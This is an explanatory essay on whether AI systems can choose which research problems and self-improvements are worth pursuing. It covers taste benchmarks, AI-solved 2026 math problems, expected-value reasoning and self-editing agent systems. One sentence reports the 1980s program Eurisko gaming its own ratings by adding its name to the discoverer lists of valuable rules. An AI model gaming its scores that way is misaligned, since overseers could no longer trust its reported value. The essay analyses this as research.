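# Can language models judge which research directions and improvements are worth pursuing?

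## What does it mean to judge what is worth improving?

Research taste is the judgement researchers use to decide what to do next when no rule or score determines the choice, such as which question to study, which odd result to investigate, which experiment to run first and when to give up. Until recently, only people needed it. AI systems now carry out a growing share of research, much of it on AI itself, which raises the question of whether they can also judge which research is worth doing.

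A language model is a program that learns to continue a passage by training on a very large amount of text. Further training teaches it to answer questions, write code and reason through problems. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It can run commands, read the output and decide what to do next, for hours if necessary. Developers make a model through a training run, in which specialised chips process large amounts of data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers. They compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

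Suppose a company gives an agent full access to its computers and tells it to make a model better, without defining "better". The agent reads through a few hundred failures and finds that the model often goes wrong on long bookkeeping jobs. The training data may have contained too few ledgers, or the training method may have rewarded quick answers over careful ones. The model may be losing track of entries it read an hour ago, in which case it would need a better way to store and retrieve notes. Or it may be adding up columns unaided, and the easiest fix would be to give it a calculator. Each diagnosis leads to weeks of different work, and the agent can't do all of it. It also has to decide whether to work on bookkeeping at all, when the same effort might make the model twice as fast or less prone to invent facts.

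People usually decide most of what is worth improving before a model is given the task. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of AI research skill, includes a sample task in which an agent must choose 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The task's designers have already fixed the model, all but a few settings of the training script, and the score, which is the average error over the nine languages, weighted equally. The agent still has to decide how much text to use from each language. The Zulu pool holds only 12 million tokens, so an equal share for Zulu would mean training on the same text more than four times, and the agent must judge whether that repetition is worth the space it takes up in the 500 million tokens. But it doesn't have to judge whether the data is what needs improving, or whether Zulu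 should count as much as Mandarin.

The difference matters a lot for recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems designing and building their own more capable successors. An agent that can only handle tasks like the one with the nine languages needs someone to keep writing tasks for it.

### Three levels of work

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how the company's employees take on more open-ended work as they gain experience. Early on, they carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as repairing an export button. Later, they are given a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and design the approach themselves. The most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on, answering questions such as "What should the team build next quarter?"

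These levels depend on who sets the goal, not on how hard the work is. Proving a theorem that someone else has stated may take extraordinary skill, but it falls short of the top level because the prover did not have to judge whether the theorem was worth proving.

Anthropic reports that Claude can find a method for an underspecified engineering problem when people supply the goal, and that it matches or outperforms skilled humans at executing a well-specified research experiment. But it also says that "large performance gaps persist" when Claude has to choose the goals in either field, and the company regards this as what separates present AI from a system that could design its own successor. Anthropic supports its claims about execution with internal figures. It offers no direct measurement of how well Claude chooses goals; the closest thing is a test of next steps in investigations that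 Anthropic's researchers had already begun.

Other laboratories describe a similar division of labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people at the company still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using the research group Epoch AI's six phases of AI development: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a decision about what to work on may fill half a page and the resulting code may fill thousands. A risk assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, provides stronger evidence. As cited in Kanke's *rTaste* (2026), METR looked at agents inside four leading laboratories and found no evidence that any laboratory relied on them to set research agendas or make budget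 decisions.

All this is evidence about what laboratories delegate. They might keep the choice of problems to themselves because agents choose badly, or because managers don't want to give it up however well agents choose. Distinguishing between these explanations requires testing the models, and the tests need a definition of what it means to judge what is worth improving.

### Research taste and its two parts

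*TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025), an early attempt to test research taste, takes its definition from the AI researchers Chris Olah and Neel Nanda. It defines taste as the intuition and good judgement that guide a researcher through open-ended decisions "without an obvious way to find the right answer". The paper then divides taste into two kinds. Strategic taste, which it compares to choosing a mountain, covers choosing a good problem and noticing when an anomaly deserves a closer look. Tactical taste, which it compares to deciding how to climb, covers designing experiments that distinguish between hypotheses and making sense of ambiguous results.

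Jaffe and Sherburn make nearly the same distinction. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and they say explicitly that their benchmark does not cover picking problems.

*Problem selection* is deciding which question, weakness or goal deserves effort, before anyone has chosen a measure of success. *Experimental taste* is deciding which experiments to run once the problem is chosen, and what to conclude from them. Both differ from *execution*, which is carrying out a chosen plan. In the bookkeeping example, problem selection is deciding that memory is the fault worth fixing. Experimental taste is trying the new memory on short ledgers first, and repeating the trial before believing the result. Execution is writing the code that stores the notes.

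The line between choosing a problem and running an experiment is not perfectly sharp. Midway through the memory experiment, the agent may notice that the model does far worse on ledgers whose dates run backwards. Mahajan and colleagues count the decision whether to drop the experiment and investigate that oddity as strategic, because it is a choice of problem.

Mahajan and colleagues list as an open question whether a researcher with one kind of taste tends to have the other. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) offers an early sign that it is possible to have one without the other. It compares AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist, and finds that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. The comparison covers only one scholar in one field, and a model can choose respectable questions without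 beating a leading scholar's. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of inferring skill at one from a score on the other.

### One word, several measurements

Researchers who write about taste in AI use the same word but often measure different things. Every study has to treat something as the right answer about a direction's worth, and in practice that choice determines what "taste" means in that study.

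Some studies compare models' choices with the opinions of people who know the field. *TASTE*, an August 2026 benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, measures how often a model prefers the same research proposal as experienced AI safety researchers. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) gives a model the goal and results of a real project and asks which of two directions the project should pursue next. The project's researchers recommended one direction, and the other comes from a similar paper. Trehan and Chopra do not treat the researchers' choice as objectively correct, so if a model consistently prefers the other direction, they record a difference in preference rather than an error.

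Others judge ideas by what a field did later. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats taste as including the choice of what to read as well as which problems and methods to take up. It measures how closely a model's proposals, written from the literature up to the end of 2025, resemble the papers that human researchers published in 2026. That measure gives no credit to a good idea that nobody pursued, so experts also reviewed proposals blind.

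Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, use citations, and they give the most formal definition of the lot. Let $c_t(p)$ be the number of new citations that a paper $p$ receives in year $t$ after publication. Its potential impact is the expected total over all future years:

$$I(p) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}[c_t(p)]$$

A model's judgement is then how often it picks the paper with the larger $I$ from two papers in the same field and period. Its skill at ideation is the expected $I$ of the ideas it proposes, and strong taste requires both. Since nobody can observe an infinite future, Tong and colleagues use the citations papers have received so far. Mahajan and colleagues use the speed at which citations accumulate.

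A third approach uses experimental results to measure taste. Kanke defines taste as judging which experiments are worth running before their outcomes are known, and then has every proposed experiment attempted, including those the agent ranked last. By Jaffe and Sherburn's definition, a researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the experimental computing has twice the experimental taste. This measure covers only the experimental part of their broader definition of taste. *Can LLMs Write Mathematics Papers?* (2025) uses "research taste" to mean the ability to formulate novel questions or select promising directions, which is closer to the part Jaffe and Sherburn leave unmeasured.

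So results that seem to conflict may be compatible. In December 2025, Mahajan and colleagues concluded that leading models lacked superhuman research taste; in October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn reported that a model outperformed their human experts. Newer models may explain part of the change. But both findings could be true of the same model, because predicting which papers will gather citations quickly is a different task from making efficient progress on an assigned problem. Similarly, experienced researchers might value a proposal to check whether a widely used safety test works, even if hardly anyone would cite it. A model that ranked the proposal low would then be wrong by the researchers' judgment but right by citation count.

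### A part of the system, or a question in a field

The options being judged also vary. An agent trying to improve itself chooses which parts of one system to change. Much of the evidence is readily available in its own failures and logs. It can alter a part, rerun the tests and see what changed, and the answer need not hold for any other system.

A scientist choosing a research question has no fixed set of components to examine. The choice depends on what other people already know and what they would do with an answer, and its value may not be clear for years. Most of the measures above test this kind of judgment. They are based on papers and proposals, so a good score is little evidence of whether a model can diagnose its own faults.

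In AI research, the same problem can be both a repair job and a scientific question, such as how a model can keep track of a very long task. The system to be improved also includes much more than the model. OpenAI describes a single improvement as the result of a long sequence of work, in which researchers design the change, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and fit the successful ideas into a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole process. What most needs improving may therefore be a misleading evaluation or software that keeps crashing, which an agent that looks only at the model will miss.

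### What "independently" requires

A model judges independently what to work on when no human supplies the goal, the shortlist or the score. A human who supplies any of these has already done part of the judging.

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment and recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, compared with about 23% for two human researchers in a week. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the project provides a great deal of evidence about the agents' judgment in designing experiments but almost none about their ability to choose problems.

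Giving a model a shortlist or a score makes the judgement easier. When Trehan and Chopra offer a model two directions, they have already filtered out the implausible ones, so the model only has to recognise a good idea. An agent working alone would have to think of one first. A score lets an agent hill-climb, which means trying change after change and keeping whatever raises the number. Without a score, the agent must decide for itself what would count as progress.

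Kanke's set-up gives the agent less of this help than most. The agent receives a recent paper and its code, with no suggested gap, direction or hypothesis. It proposes five experiments and sets the threshold each must pass. A person still picked the paper, however. The agent also knows that all five experiments will run whatever order it puts them in, so it never has to give up one to run another, as it would in a laboratory with a limited budget.

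An agent can be independent in this sense while pursuing a purpose that someone else gave it. Human scientists choose their own problems within a department's remit or a funder's programme. "Make this model better" is a similarly broad purpose, whereas "lower the average error on these nine languages" already specifies how success will be measured. An independent agent can also remain under human control. OpenAI's staff decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, and they could keep that power over an agent that found all its own problems.

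## Why is choosing a problem different from solving one?

Someone solving a problem already has a goal, and often has a quick way to tell when they have reached it. One example is the Jacobian conjecture, which was open from 1939 until 2026. It concerns polynomial maps, which use only addition and multiplication to send each point in a space to another point. According to the conjecture, a map that is reversible close to every point must be reversible overall. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable to find a map in three dimensions for which this is false. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes the map out in three lines and gives three points that it sends to the same place, which anyone who remembers enough algebra can check on paper.

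Alpöge could not have used a calculation of that kind to determine whether the conjecture was worth working on. A person choosing a problem has to supply the goal, and can check it only against other people's opinions and, eventually, the results.

It can take years to learn whether a research direction was worth choosing. In his 2021 doctoral dissertation, Luis Martínez-Zoroa studied the equations of fluid flow without computers, when computer-assisted proofs were becoming the dominant method. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how this approach made him and his adviser, Diego Córdoba, oddballs in their field. By 2023 the pair had shown that a frictionless fluid can reach infinite speed under a rough outside force. Many partial results of that sort lead nowhere, so nobody could tell from this one how far the approach would go. In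 September 2026, two teams using AI relied heavily on the approach, and one of them, at OpenAI, settled the Navier–Stokes problem, perhaps the best-known open question about fluids. Even this success is noisy evidence about the original choice, because a sensible choice can fail through bad luck, and one success doesn't show how many equally unfashionable dissertations came to nothing.

Researchers also don't usually learn how the directions they rejected would have turned out. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only barely faster than the number of points. Most people who worked on this unit distance conjecture tried to prove it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved it with a construction that uses algebraic number theory. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom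 and colleagues, collects the reactions of nine mathematicians. One of them, Melanie Matchett Wood, believes that the right group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent a similar amount of time looking for one. But for 80 years they had no particular reason to look.

Some early feedback would even have discouraged them. Will Sawin explains in the same paper that the natural way to generalise Erdős's construction is to replace his number system with a single, fixed, more complicated one. This gives exactly Erdős's old bound whichever system one picks, so a researcher would reasonably conclude that the choice didn't matter. The model's construction works because it uses an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated systems. Jacob Tsimerman had considered this while trying to build a counterexample, but found the idea "very scary" and knew that it often fails.

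The worth of a problem also depends on what other people are doing. A theorem is true no matter who proves it first, but a second proof a month later usually adds much less. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes the mathematician van Doorn returning to unfinished projects because he believed he had to finish them soon if he wanted them to be his.

A problem's value also depends on what its result makes possible. Gao (2026) records in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* that one mathematician had an infinite family of counterexamples a day after the first, and another had a geometric explanation three days later. Gao then built maps that send any chosen number of points to the same place. The unit distance result has a more mixed legacy so far. Thomas Bloom, another of the nine mathematicians, thinks it shows that number theory has more to offer geometry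 than people suspected. But he also expects some disappointment, because a proof of the conjecture would probably have required powerful new geometric tools and the counterexample didn't. So the value of working on the conjecture depended on whether it was true, which nobody knew when they chose to work on it.

### The choice as an expected value

One way to put these considerations together is to treat each direction as a bet. Let $p_d$ be the probability that direction $d$ succeeds, $V_d$ the value of success, and $c_d$ the cost of the attempt in the same units. The expected value of the direction is

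$$E(d) = p_d V_d - c_d$$

and it is worth choosing only if no other use of the same effort has a higher one:

$$E(d) \geq \max_{j \neq d} E(j)$$

Suppose every research direction takes the same effort. A direction worth 10, with a 0.6 chance of success, has an expected value of 6. A researcher who becomes much better at solving problems might raise the chance to 0.9 and the expected value to 9, but even a perfect solver could get only 10. Another researcher, whose solving ability hasn't improved, notices a direction worth 100 with a 0.2 chance of success, which has an expected value of 20.

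But the example depends heavily on the large problem being worth 100. If the researcher has overestimated that value by a factor of three, the expected value of working on it is about 6.7, and improving the odds on the small problem would have been better. The two plans are equal when the large problem is worth 45. Someone choosing ambitious problems therefore needs a roughly accurate estimate of their worth, which is hard to develop because feedback is late and one-sided. Skill at solving problems still matters. Raising the chance of success on the large problem from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 10 to the expected value, whereas raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 on the small one added 3.

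The formula also wrongly assigns no value to anything short of success. In August 2026 Anthropic asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026). The hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are spread out, lie on a single line. Claude failed to prove it in that attempt, but Anthropic reports that the model raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. A fuller formula would add up the value of every possible outcome, each multiplied by its probability.

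Bernhard Riemann weighed whether to pursue the same problem in 1859. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the passage in which Riemann calls the hypothesis very probable and says that he has put aside the search for a proof. He had made a few brief attempts without success, and his immediate objective didn't appear to need a proof. So the chance of success looked low, the value for his purposes looked small, and he had better uses for his time. Alpöge and Claude produced a proof in November 2026, in 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code.

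Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, gave researchers similar advice in a 1986 talk, "You and Your Research". He used to ask colleagues over lunch what the important problems in their field were, and later why they weren't working on them. Time travel, teleportation and antigravity would change the world, but Hamming didn't call them important problems because nobody had an "attack", meaning a reasonable way to begin. In the formula, their $V$ is enormous and their $p$ is close to zero. He also observed that great scientists keep ten or twenty important problems in mind and drop everything else when a new idea gives them an attack on one. That habit makes sense if $V$ changes slowly and $p$ can rise suddenly.

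### What solving skill tells the chooser

A good solver can estimate $p$ and $c$ better than a poor one, as OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes illustrates. The problem is whether a fluid with friction that starts out moving smoothly can ever reach infinite speed. OpenAI began with several famous problems at once, along with some easier ones. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how nearly 100 agents surprised the staff by settling the easier, frictionless version of the question in about 50 hours. The staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other prize problems. They had learned from the solved problem which unsolved one was within reach, but they already knew from the prize list that Navier–Stokes mattered.

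When solving problems takes little effort, estimates of $p$ can even become unnecessary. Daniel Litt observes in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that human mathematicians choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how a team of mathematicians tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems without having to guess in advance which ones it would improve on. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36.

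But trawling needs a list of problems, and whoever wrote the list has already judged which ones are interesting. It also works only if attempts are cheap. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost of solving Navier–Stokes in the millions of dollars, and at that price even a large company has to choose which problems to attempt.

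Skill at solving problems does help somewhat in judging $V$, because an expert can often work out what else would follow from a theorem. But a proof can't establish how much those consequences matter compared with those of another theorem or with a cure for a disease.

### Problem finding in an art school

The psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi tried to watch people choose a problem. Their long-term study of students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago began in 1963, according to Freeman (2009), in *The Artists Project*. The MIT Press Reader's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* describes how 31 students came one at a time to a studio with 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, a steel gearshift and a glass prism. Each student had an hour to pick some of the objects, arrange them on an empty table and draw them, and could divide the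 time between selecting and drawing as they liked.

About half the students settled on an arrangement within minutes and spent the rest of the hour refining the drawing, which the psychologists called problem solving. The others handled the objects, swapped them, started again and sometimes kept rearranging until the hour was nearly over. This was called problem finding. Boing Boing's *A 1964 art school study predicted who would still be painting* reports that a panel of art critics judged the second group's drawings more original. The problem finders were also more likely to be working as artists at a follow-up, which took place five years later according to Boing Boing and seven according to edCircuit.

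The study suggests that looking longer for a problem makes the work better, but it can't establish this. The sample of 31 was small, and the psychologists did not assign students to a way of working, so the slower students may have been more talented or more committed to art. The design is still useful because it gave all the students the same materials and one hour, but let them choose the problem. A test with a fixed still life would have missed the difference between the groups.

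### Who chose the problems that AI solved in 2026?

The mathematical results of 2026 are very strong evidence that AI can solve problems, but they resemble the test with the fixed still life because people chose every problem.

For decades, people had considered the unit distance conjecture worth working on. Erdős posed it and returned to it many times. In 1982 he offered 300 dollars for an answer, and he later raised the prize to 500. In April 2026 Bloom put it on a list of the top ten Erdős problems. OpenAI (2026) explains in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* that the company was evaluating a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's problems that included this one, so neither people nor the model had singled it out for the model to work on.

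Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture in 1939, and the mathematician Stephen Smale included it in a 1998 list of 18 major problems for the next century. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, with suggesting the problem in conversation.

The question of whether smooth solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations always stay smooth goes back to Jean Leray's work in 1934. The Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of seven prize problems in 2000, and Charles Fefferman wrote the official description. OpenAI's staff decided to try all the open prize problems after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of them. They also gave separate groups of agents different versions of the statement, some to prove and some to disprove. About 10,000 agents then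 found the answer, 88 hours after the effort began.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), argues that this proof removes the objection that the famous problems AI had solved just happened to be easy for it. His reason is that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the problem to watch. He is right about AI's ability to solve problems, but the hypothesis was posed in 1859, so its proof is no better than the earlier solutions as evidence that AI can find such a problem.

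Nobody asked these systems to choose problems, so none of this shows that AI chooses badly. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg that people have tried to get machines to ask questions and "they're abysmal", because the questions are boring, obviously true or obviously false. That is one expert's impression from July 2026, not backed by a count. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, guesses in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that AI will soon reach a high level at asking interesting questions too.

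### Solvers choose subproblems

This may overstate the difference between solving a problem and choosing one. Someone looking for a hard proof must repeatedly decide what to try next. If AI can do that well enough to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, perhaps it already has most of the abilities needed to choose problems.

The unit distance proof gives this argument some support. Bloom writes that to find the counterexample, a mathematician would have needed to be spending significant time on the conjecture, be seriously trying to disprove it, believe in extending Erdős's construction to other number fields, and know the relevant theory. Only the last of these is purely knowledge. OpenAI met the first condition by giving the model the problem, but the model met the next two itself. Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning, found that it spent a significant majority of its effort looking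 for a counterexample, though most experts thought the conjecture was true. Shankar suggests several possible reasons, including good intuition and a built-in preference for constructions. Such a preference would look like excellent judgement on this problem, but it would look like poor judgement on problems where a construction isn't the answer.

Gowers offers a way to measure how much choosing a proof involves. He imagines giving an expert the shortest set of hints from which they could reconstruct it, such as "look for a counterexample" or "generalise the best known construction". If the hints take $k$ bits to write down and the expert then needs time $t$, the difficulty is roughly

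$$2^k + t$$

because someone without the hints might have to search through all $2^k$ possible sequences. Each extra yes-or-no choice of direction doubles the search. Gowers's hunch is that the unit distance proof needs a fairly short set of hints, and that the 2015 proof of a related conjecture by Larry Guth and Nets Katz would need a much longer one. He doesn't expect AI to stay limited to the short ones.

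So solvers do choose directions. But they value them differently. Let $G$ be success on the main problem and $V$ its value. The worth of solving a subproblem $s$, as a step towards $G$, is the amount by which it raises the chance of success, multiplied by $V$:

$$W(s) = \big[P(G \mid s) - P(G)\big]\,V$$

$V$ is the same for every subproblem, so it doesn't affect their order. A solver can therefore rank them without knowing whether the main problem is worth solving.

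Feedback is better at this level too. An agent finds out within hours or days whether its subproblems led to a proof, and its developers can run it again to see where other choices would have led. OpenAI ran its models on the unit distance problem repeatedly to measure how often they succeed with different amounts of computing, but nobody can rerun the 80 years in which mathematicians tried to prove the conjecture.

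Claude's August result on the zeta function was worth publishing even though it did very little to advance the original goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic doesn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof, but mathematicians care about the zeros for other reasons. Recognising the result's value therefore requires a standard other than progress towards the original goal.

Whether a task is choosing a problem or solving one also depends on the starting goal. Riemann wanted to count primes, and his hypothesis was a subproblem he could do without. Similarly, repairing a model's memory is a subproblem for an agent whose developers have settled on a score, because the agent can try to estimate how many points the repair would add. Without a score, the agent has to decide whether the repair is a problem worth working on.

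## How could an AI system decide which part of itself to improve?

An agent with a purpose and a record of its own failures can choose what to improve in a loop. It measures how often it fails and at what, then traces the failures to a component, such as a tool, an instruction or a gap in its training data. It estimates how much a repair would help and what resources it would take, tries a promising repair on a small scale, and checks the gain on tasks it didn't use to develop the repair. Then it reviews its failures again, since the repair may have changed which of them matters most.

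Suppose the bookkeeping agent does each job in three stages. It reads the ledger correctly with probability 0.95, retrieves the right earlier entries with probability 0.70, and gets the arithmetic right with probability 0.90. A job succeeds only if all three stages do, so if the stages fail independently, the agent succeeds on 59.9% of jobs (0.95 × 0.70 × 0.90). The table shows the effect of halving the error rate of one stage at a time.

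| Stage repaired | Success rate of the stage | Success rate of the whole job | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.95 to 0.975 | 61.4% | 1.6 |
| Retrieval | 0.70 to 0.85 | 72.7% | 12.8 |
| Arithmetic | 0.90 to 0.95 | 63.2% | 3.3 |

In general, if the whole job succeeds with probability $P$ and stage $i$ with probability $p_i$, halving that stage's errors adds

$$\Delta_i = P\,\frac{1-p_i}{2p_i}$$

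so the weakest stage offers the largest gain. But suppose that repairing retrieval means rebuilding the agent's memory, which costs ten units of effort, while repairing the arithmetic means adding a calculator, which costs one. The calculator then returns 3.3 points per unit and the new memory only 1.3. The memory would have to cost less than about 3.9 times as much as the calculator to come out ahead.

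Ranking repairs by gain per unit of effort makes sense only if the agent can use the effort it saves. Even perfect arithmetic would raise success on the whole job to only 66.5%, so an agent with ten units of effort and no other improvements to try should rebuild its memory. With eleven units, it should make both repairs and reach 76.7%. The combined gain is slightly larger than the sum of the separate gains because retrieving the right entries helps more when the agent then adds them up correctly.

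Small gains also take more jobs to confirm. To distinguish the calculator's 3.3-point gain from chance by two standard errors, the agent would need to run about 1,700 jobs with the calculator and 1,700 without it. The new memory would need only about 110 of each. If jobs take a lot of time or money to run, this difference could reverse the ranking again. Testing the arithmetic stage alone would take only about 220 trials of each version, but it would miss any problems the calculator causes elsewhere.

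An agent that tries many repairs also has to guard against luck. Suppose it solves half its tasks, makes 80 edits that do nothing, and tests each on a new random sample of 60 tasks. The luckiest edit will typically look about 15 percentage points better than the original. That is why the agent needs to check the edit on unseen tasks, where the luck won't carry over.

### When is a pilot experiment worth its price?

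The table assumes that the agent knows what each repair would do. Usually it doesn't, and it may want to run a pilot experiment before committing itself. The *value of information* is the amount by which the pilot improves the agent's expected result:

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid s]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

Here $a$ is an action, $U(a)$ is its benefit minus its cost, and $s$ is the result of the pilot. A pilot is worth nothing if its result can't change the agent's decision, even if the agent learns a lot from it.

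Suppose each percentage point is worth one unit of effort, and the new memory is equally likely to add 12.8 points or none. It would add 6.4 points on average but take ten units of effort, so an agent without a pilot should not add it. With a pilot that was always right, the agent would add the memory only when it works, for a net benefit of 2.8 units. Since that happens half the time, the pilot is worth up to 1.4 units. A pilot that is right 80% of the time is worth only about 0.1 units. One that is right 75% of the time is worth nothing, because even after an encouraging result, the memory's expected benefit would be less than the effort it takes.

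Often the agent has many options and can test each a little at a time. This is a *bandit problem*, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Playing only the machine that has paid best so far risks missing a better one, and playing all of them equally wastes money on bad ones. One common solution is Thompson sampling. For each option, the agent counts the successes $n_s$ and failures $n_f$ and draws a random number from $\text{Beta}(1+n_s,\,1+n_f)$. It then tests the option with the highest draw.

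For example, an option with 12 successes in 20 tests has a distribution centred near 0.59. For an untested option, the method is equally likely to draw any number from 0 to 1, so that option has a 41% chance of beating the tested one. If it then fails five times in a row, its chance drops to about 1%. The method therefore tests new options often at first, but soon rarely tests the bad ones.

### Interestingness and proof

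As early as the 1970s, a program called AM was choosing its own work. Douglas Lenat wrote it for his doctorate at Stanford, and it started with about 115 elementary mathematical concepts and some 250 rules of thumb for extending them and judging the results. It kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or generalising a concept that had too few examples. Each task had a list of reasons and a numerical priority, which depended on how interesting the concepts involved were according to the rules. AM always worked on the task with the highest priority. It arrived this way at the natural numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

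AM eventually ran out of productive things to do, and Lenat blamed its fixed rules of thumb. His next program, Eurisko, could rate and change its rules. In 1981 it designed a fleet of spaceships that won a national tournament of the war game Traveller, though Lenat had steered the search and gave himself about 60% of the credit. Eurisko also produced a rule that got a very high rating by finding valuable rules and adding its name to the list of their discoverers.

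Lenat and John Seely Brown reconsidered both programs in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984). AM had made new concepts by slightly altering short programs in the language Lisp. Lisp suits mathematics so well that a small alteration often yields another meaningful concept, whereas in a less suitable notation most alterations would yield nonsense. So Lenat had shaped AM's choices both by writing the rules for rating interest and by picking a notation in which interesting ideas lay close together. In the same year, Graeme Ritchie and F. K. Hanna argued that Lenat's published account of AM didn't match the program closely enough to explain its results.

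Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, uses proof instead of interest to choose improvements. The machine searches for changes to its own code and makes one only after proving that it would raise the machine's expected utility, a number that measures how well it achieves its goal. *Goedel Machines* explains that the machine can also rewrite its utility function, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to the present one. The machine ignores any improvement whose usefulness is undecidable. A person supplies the first utility function, which determines what counts as an improvement from then on.

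Hardly any useful change to a real agent comes with such a proof. For instance, a tool that suits one model and setting can confuse the agent in another. This could be true even of a testing tool, which would seem to help any agent that writes code.

### Agents that edit their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests changes instead of requiring proof that they help. Its system improves a coding agent's scaffold, which is the instructions, tools and procedures around a language model. The model itself does not change. The system keeps an archive of every version that can still edit code. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, with better odds for versions that score well and have few working children. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, lists possible improvements and chooses one. The parent makes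 that change to its own code, and the system tests the resulting child.

Over 80 rounds, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs and feature requests from open-source software. Some of the changes were ones a good engineer might suggest. One version could replace a single passage in a file, while earlier versions had to overwrite the whole file. Another made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best.

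Testing is the main expense, so the system tests in stages. It first gives every child 10 tasks to check whether the child can edit code at all. Those that pass get another 50. Only a child that solves more than 40% of these and ranks in the top two of the archive gets 140 more. Even so, a run costs about $22,000.

The archive mattered a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues always branched from the highest-scoring agent, the final score was only 39.7%. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

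The version of an agent with the best current score is not necessarily the best one to build on. An edit can raise the score by helping with the benchmark's tasks without making the agent any better at editing itself. Another edit may add a tool that becomes useful only several edits later. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) correlated each version's score with the best score that any of its descendants later reached. On a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was only 0.285 for the Darwin machine's measure and 0.444 for that of the Self-Improving Coding Agent, a similar system. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how the Self-Improving Coding Agent makes its best version the editor, then has one sub-agent study the archive and propose a change and another write the code.

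Wang and colleagues instead judge a version by its *clade*, which is the version together with all its descendants. Their estimate for version $a$ pools the test results of the whole clade $C(a)$:

$$\hat{M}(a) = \frac{\sum_{b \in C(a)} n_s(b)}{\sum_{b \in C(a)} \big(n_s(b) + n_f(b)\big)}$$

This estimate correlated at 0.778 with the best later score. The calculation left out the branch containing that score so that it couldn't help to predict itself. Some of the advantage may come from having more test results. The 0.778 figure gives more weight to estimates based on more tests, and without that weighting the correlation is 0.512, not far above the Self-Improving Coding Agent's 0.444. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the unweighted gap is much wider, with correlations of 0.873 and 0.274.

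The Huxley-Gödel machine uses Thompson sampling on these pooled counts to decide which version to modify. A separate rule decides when to stop testing old versions and make a new one. After $N$ tests the machine may have about $N^{0.6}$ versions, so 800 tests allow about 55. With 800 tests, its best agent solved 56.7% of the 60 tasks, against 53.3% for the Darwin machine and 50.0% for the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which broke down partway through. Those leads are only two and four tasks. A longer run provides better evidence that the improvements are real. It raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4% on the full benchmark of 500 tasks, and the same agent rose from 34.8% to 40.1% on related tasks that the search had never used.

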